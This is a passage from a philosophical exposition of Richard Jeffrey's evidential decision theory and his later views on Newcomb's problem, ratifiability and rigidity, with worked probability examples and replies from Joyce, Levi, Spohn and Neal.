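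Van Fraassen supposed that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other as well. The two prisoners' acts then remain correlated even given the first prisoner's decision. If he has decided to confess but keeps silent, his partner has probably kept silent too, and he serves 1 year instead of 4. So silence is ratifiable and confessing is not, although Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still the right choice. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor predicts what people do rather than what they decide. Taking both boxes is then worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $900,000, whichever the person has decided to do. These are the same figures as in Jeffrey's original theory.

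Jeffrey later wrote in *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases", citing page 20 of the 1990 paperback. He almost certainly meant van Fraassen's variant, which Sobel quotes from page 20 of the 1983 edition. Jeffrey had already conceded the point in that edition, which also introduced the rule. Its preface claims the right answer in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that Jeffrey added the aside at the last minute.

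Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is as plausible as Jeffrey thought. It is hard to believe that one prisoner would have a stroke if and only if the other did. But a general rule has to give the right answer in any possible case, and Sobel thinks the popcorn case is a more natural counterexample. If the cinema-goer has decided to go, he expects popcorn and is glad to be going. If he has decided to stay but finds himself heading for the lobby, the hidden signal has probably moved him, so again there is probably popcorn. Only going is ratifiable, even though he began nearly sure that the vendor had sold out.

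Joyce, who has defended the causal theory at length, concluded in 2007 that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability were not compelling. He also held that valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly presuppose causal decision theory, which would not help Jeffrey. A definition in Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) helps to show why one might think so. It takes the probability of each state on the supposition that the agent performs a given act, and uses those probabilities to evaluate all the alternatives. This gives the right answer for van Fraassen's prisoners. On the supposition that one of them confesses, his partner has probably confessed too, so silence would mean 10 years in prison, not 1. But Lewis's formula also holds the probabilities fixed across the alternatives, and picking out states for which this is legitimate takes causal judgment.

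Using this definition, Skyrms proved that if an act stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the probabilities of the states given the acts change smoothly, the act has the highest causal expected utility when the agent performs it. He also proved that no coherent model of smooth deliberation can make the evidential and causal values agree at the end in every case.

His counterexample involves a "nice demon" who is certain to predict the agent's choice. The demon arranges the payoffs so that act 1 pays 1 if he predicted act 1, act 2 pays 2 if he predicted act 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. By Jeffrey's formula, the acts are worth 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. But an agent who settles on act 1 is sure that the demon has prepared for it, so by the causal formula act 1 is worth 1 and act 2 is worth nothing. Thinking longer can't remove this difference between the formulas, because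 the agent gives a mismatch zero probability. If reflection alone could raise that probability, someone could buy a bet on a mismatch from her for nothing and sell it back to her at a profit.

### Two draws from one urn

Jeffrey continued to look to deliberation for a solution. He later said that the 1988 paper "How to Probabilize a Newcomb Problem" had recast ratifiability in terms of how an agent's probabilities change. *Decision* cites that paper in setting out a model of this change.

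The chooser and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, independently of each other. A ticket marked "2" means both boxes and a ticket marked "1" means one. The chooser does not know the proportion x of tickets marked "2", and at first she treats every value of x as equally likely. Her own draw is therefore evidence about the urn, and so about the predictor's draw, which she can't influence. As she deliberates, her opinion shifts towards urns full of 2s. At time t its density is (t + 1)xᵗ, which is flat at t = 0 and piles up near x = 1 as t grows. Averaging over x gives

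P(A) = (t + 1)/(t + 2)

P(A & B) = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

and therefore

P(B | A) = (t + 2)/(t + 3)

P(B | not-A) = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

A footnote in the manuscript misprints P(A) as (t + 1)/(t + 3). The two conditional probabilities differ by 1/(t + 3). At the start the difference is 1/3, and taking one box is worth about $666,667, while taking both is worth about $334,333. At t = 997 the difference is exactly .001 and each act is worth $2,000. After that, taking both boxes is worth more. Jeffrey measured t in thousandths of a minute, so the chooser changes her preference after about a minute's thought.

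By then she is 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes, and the model does not explain why. Her opinion could equally have drifted towards urns full of 1s. The gap would have shrunk at the same rate, and two boxes would again have become preferable after t = 997, with each act worth about $999,000 at that point. If her preferences drove the drift, as they do in Skyrms's model, it would be towards 1s, since she prefers one box at the start. She would then stop where the two acts were tied, about 99.9% sure that she would take one box.

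The reversal also depends on her giving some credence to mixed urns. If she is certain that the tickets are either all 2s or all 1s, the two draws must match. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, right up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey accepted this result but found its premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

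## Jeffrey's denial that Newcomb problems are decisions, 1993 to 2004, and the replies

In 1988 Jeffrey still regarded Newcomb's problem as a decision and thought that taking both boxes was right. He later came to think that a person facing such a problem has nothing to decide. It is hard to say exactly when he changed his mind. In a note on page 113 of *Subjective Probability* (2004), he wrote that his papers of 1988 and 1993 still treated Newcomb problems as decisions, "a position which I now renounce". He had already made the denial in *Decision*, which is undated but cites nothing later than 1993. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) counts the 1996 paper "Decision Kinematics" among Jeffrey's changes of mind, so the denial may have first appeared in print in that 1996 paper.

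Jeffrey's denial that Newcomb problems are decisions grew out of a question about causation. In *Probability Kinematics and Causality*, Jeffrey (1993) asked what features of your probabilities show that you think one thing promotes another, rather than that the second promotes the first or that some third thing promotes both.

### What stays fixed as opinions change

Correlation can't settle this question, because it holds in both directions. If smokers are more likely than others to die early, people who die early are more likely than others to have smoked. Jeffrey, like the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, answered the question by looking at which probabilities stay the same while others change.

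For example, the ordinary smoker's chance of a short life is .73 if he smokes and .41 if he quits. If he starts out undecided and then becomes 90% sure that he will go on smoking, those two risks stay the same, but the probability that he smokes, given that he will die early, rises from .64 to .94. Jeffrey called the constancy of the two risks rigidity. On this account, you treat A as promoting B if you think B more likely given A than given not-A, and if P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) stay fixed as P(A) varies.

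Rigidity also underlies Jeffrey's rule for learning from uncertain evidence. He and his wife once came across New York's mayor, David Dinkins, on Broadway. They became nearly sure who he was, but could not have put into words the sensations that convinced them. Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. If an experience changes your probability for E directly, and your probabilities conditional on E and on not-E stay fixed, then for any X,

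new P(X) = P(X | E) × new P(E) + P(X | not-E) × new P(not-E).

In a decision, E is an act whose probability changes because the agent is making up her mind. If rigidity holds for her acts, their desirabilities also stay constant while she deliberates. Jeffrey thought this made his 1965 formula adequate for genuine decisions after all, without the causal hypotheses in Skyrms's theory, the causal theory he liked best.

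### The smoker's gene, with numbers

In a Newcomb problem, according to Jeffrey, rigidity holds for the deep state instead of the act. His main example was Fisher's smoking gene. Let C be having the bad version of the gene, which the smoker thinks .3 probable. Her other probabilities are:

| | Bad version (C) | Good version (not-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of smoking (A) | .9 | .5 |
| Probability of cancer (B) | .2 | .01 |

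These four numbers stay fixed whatever she learns about her gene, and C screens off smoking from cancer. Her probability of smoking is .9 × .3 + .5 × .7 = .62. Her risks of cancer are then:

P(B | A) = (.9 × .2 × .3 + .5 × .01 × .7) / .62 = .093

P(B | not-A) = (.1 × .2 × .3 + .5 × .01 × .7) / .38 = .025

The following payoffs are a reconstruction, chosen because they reproduce the differences that Jeffrey reports. Without cancer, smoking is worth 100 and quitting 95. With cancer, smoking is worth 1 and quitting 0. So:

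des(smoke) = .907 × 100 + .093 × 1 = 90.8

des(quit) = .975 × 95 + .025 × 0 = 92.6

Quitting is ahead by 1.8. But if she learned that she had the bad version, her risk of cancer would be .2 whether or not she smoked, and smoking would be ahead by 4.2. If she learned that she had the good version, smoking would be ahead by 4.96. Quitting looks better only because it is evidence about the gene. The probability of the bad version is .44 given that she smokes and .08 given that she quits. The preference can reverse even if she is uncertain about her gene. With these numbers, smoking has the higher desirability whenever her probability for the bad version is below about .20 or above about .93.

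In an ordinary decision, the agent can bring the probability of an act close to 1 by choosing it, or close to 0 by rejecting it. The probability that the smoker in Jeffrey's model will smoke stays between .5 and .9 whatever she learns about her gene. Her genes determine which of two gambles she faces, one with odds on smoking of 9 to 1 and the other with odds of 1 to 1. She can't choose between the gambles or control how hers turns out. Jeffrey also concluded, therefore, that she is "not so much trying to make [her] mind up" as trying to discover how it is already made up. He expected people who had "quit" many times to recognise the predicament.

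Jeffrey nevertheless called continuing to smoke "the wiser move", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the smoker has no decision to make. He explained that she prefers smoking as the outcome of whichever gamble she is in, although she chooses neither the gamble nor the outcome. On this reading, her preference is only a hope about how she will behave. He also thought there was much to be said for preferring to quit, since quitting would be better news, and he could accept both preferences because neither was advice about what to do.

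### Beliefs about one's own acts

Joyce replied in 2007 that deliberating agents are free to believe what they like about their own immediate acts. A person's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of her act that she can create new evidence about it that outweighs any earlier correlation. Statistics may give the smoker a .62 probability of smoking. But if she decides to quit and throws her cigarettes away, her decision is better evidence about what she will do than anything she knows about her gene, and her probability of smoking can fall well below .5. Jeffrey's limits of .5 and .9 apply only if the probabilities of smoking given each version of the gene stay fixed while she deliberates, and Joyce's argument gives her a reason to let them change.

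Joyce's reply is more convincing the better a person's decisions predict her behaviour. A smoker who has thrown her cigarettes away six times before may reasonably doubt that she will stick to a seventh decision to quit. Nobody has similar trouble carrying out a decision to take one box rather than two, so the reply is stronger in Newcomb's original problem. Joyce concluded that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and count against the evidential theory. But they count against it only if the agent is free and her choice remains evidence about the box while she deliberates.

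Isaac Levi held, more radically, that a deliberating agent can have no probabilities for the acts she is choosing among. One argument for this view assumes that an agent's willingness to bet reveals her probabilities. Suppose you slightly prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a free ticket that pays $100 if you order coffee. You take the ticket and order coffee. Your behavior reflects how little you mind giving up the tea, not how probable you thought it was that you would order coffee.

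If Levi is right, Jeffrey's account can't work even for ordinary decisions, because there is no P(A) to vary. Włodek Rabinowicz answered in 2002 that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction, and Jeffrey endorsed his answer. The coffee example supports Rabinowicz and Jeffrey at least as well as it supports Levi. It shows that a bet is a poor way to measure your opinion about what you will order, but you may still have an opinion. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) groups Levi's and Joyce's views together, because on both the agent's beliefs do not compel her to decide one way. The two views differ over whether those beliefs can include a probability for the act itself.

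### Does Newcomb's story fix too much?

Jeffrey saw that the gene model fits Newcomb's original problem less well. You can surely take either one box or both, so no hidden state seems to have committed you to a gamble between them. He thought the problem was bizarre because it presents the acts as open to you while tying them to a state that is already settled. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs all the way round to its start, in which each step makes sense but the whole does not.

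He also had a more precise argument, which is that the story gives the agent too many probabilities. It makes acts good predictors of states, and states good predictors of acts. But these probabilities together fix the odds on the act:

P(A) / P(not-A) = [P(A | B) × P(B | not-A)] / [P(not-A | B) × P(B | A)]

Suppose that the predictor is right about 90% of the people who make each choice, so that P(B | A) = .9 and P(B | not-A) = .1, and that 90% of those who face an empty box take both boxes, so that P(A | B) = .9. The odds that you take both boxes are then (.9 × .1) / (.1 × .9), or even. If P(A | B) is .99 instead, they are 11 to 1. As long as these three conditional probabilities stay fixed, the odds do too, so you can't become surer of either act and can't decide. In an ordinary problem you know only P(B | A) and P(B | not-A), and P(A | B) changes as you make up your mind.

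The algebra is correct, but Nozick's story does not have to hold P(A | B) fixed, and Jeffrey's own formula for desirability does not use that probability. If P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) stay at .9 and .1 while your probability of taking both boxes rises from .5 to .9, P(A | B) rises from .9 to about .99, and nothing prevents you from deciding.

If anything, Nozick's wording gives too little information. He wrote that the being's prediction about your choice will almost certainly be correct. Levi pointed out in 1975 that such a predictor need not be reliable about both kinds of chooser, a point Neal (2026) discusses in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. If 99% of people take both boxes, someone who always predicts two boxes is right 99% of the time and wrong about every one-boxer. Neal therefore stipulates that the predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who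 take both.

### A predictor who stays reliable

Jeffrey's other reason for rejecting the problem is that P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) should not stay fixed as the agent makes up her mind. His best illustration comes from a comparison Douglas Hofstadter used in 1983 to argue that prisoners who think alike should both keep silent. Two bright children work out the same sum separately, and each expects the other to get the same answer, just as each prisoner expects the other to reason to the same choice.

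Suppose the question is only whether the answer is odd or even, and each child is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Before a girl starts work, she thinks the probability that her friend will write "even" is .82 if she herself writes "even" and .18 if she writes "odd". Once she is 99% sure that the answer is even, these probabilities are about .90 and .83, so if she wrote "odd" by mistake, she would still expect her friend to write "even". The gap has shrunk from .64 to about .07 because she has learned about the common cause of their answers, which is the sum. Jeffrey thought that Hofstadter went wrong by treating the initial gap as if it would last. He said that a prisoner's problem is ignorance of what is moving her, not indecision.

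Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require the gap to last. Nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her probability that the prediction is correct given either act. The predictor is just as accurate for someone like her when she is leaning towards one box or has just remembered Nozick's arguments for two. P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) therefore stay fixed as P(A) varies. By Jeffrey's test, she treats taking both boxes as promoting an empty box. Yet she is sure that the predictor filled the box or left it empty before she began to think, and that she cannot influence its contents.

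So if such a state of mind is possible, correlation and rigidity are not enough to show that someone makes a causal judgement. Jeffrey replied that such constancy is too hard to believe. This is a claim about how people's opinions would behave, and it is weaker than saying that the story makes no sense.

Neal argues that realistic set-ups can meet the conditions, since the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The predictor could sort people into groups, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict from records of what earlier members of each group chose. Groups differ, on average, in almost everything, so they probably differ in how often they take one box. Neal was answering the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who had asked defenders of Newcomb's problem for a fully described case with believable probabilities.

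Whether the participant's choice gives her evidence about the prediction depends on what she already knows. In a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues that Neal criticises, a contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and the predictor has asked her only about this. She knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, so she can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, and her choice adds no evidence. Neal changes the story so that she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her fellow students think. Her choice may then be a sign of what they would do, but only if she doesn't think her unusual career makes her a poor guide to them.

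In a variant of the problem, participants choose at random. Half take one box with probability .8, and the other half with probability .2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, and predicts each group's more common choice, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who knows that her probability of taking one box is .8 can infer that the million is there, whichever choice she ends up making. As in Jeffrey's gene model, her act is no longer evidence about the million once she knows her probability, and Neal's condition fails.

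Jeffrey could make the same point against the categories. If a woman notices a strong inclination to take both boxes, she may conclude that people in her category usually do, and a late switch to one box would then do little to convince her that the million is there. But, as with the tickle defence, even a slight remaining link between her choice and the million is enough to give one box the higher value under Jeffrey's formula.

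Neal thinks that people in these realistic cases should take both boxes, since they can't affect what is in them. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks could work only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation would be conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the simulated person, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that the causal theory then recommends taking one box, because her choice may affect the contents.

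### A decision already taken

Spohn defends taking one box on causal grounds without any simulation. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that something must be wrong with a conception of rationality that leaves its followers complaining when others are rewarded. He separates the decision from the act. Eells had assumed that some hidden factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause, leading to the act and also influencing the prediction. In that case the agent should decide on one box and carry out her decision when she stands in front of the boxes.

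He compares this with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and if you have it, you get the money whether or not you later drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink. Spohn thinks you should make up your mind to drink before midnight, in a way that rules out reconsidering, and then drink.

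His treatment of smoking shows how narrow the exception is. He agrees with other causal theorists that a person who desires to smoke should do so if a gene causes both the desire and cancer. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like this second case.

On Spohn's account, a chooser who first hears of the boxes after the prediction must have been committed to one box all along. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. He points out that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that reflection often reveals a commitment they already had. Jeffrey said much the same about the smoker, but concluded that she had nothing left to decide.

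Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion, which is a serious difficulty for Spohn. If the chooser can still reconsider, then by the causal reasoning Spohn accepts, she will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. If she can't, then Jeffrey is right that she is not making a decision in front of the boxes, and advice about what to do there comes too late to affect her choice.

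Jeffrey died before he could answer Joyce, Spohn or Neal. In his last book he admitted that he had been slow to take the causal decision theorists seriously, but he still did not think that a theory of decision had to begin with causation. He claimed that causality emerges from the way a person's probabilities at different times fit together.
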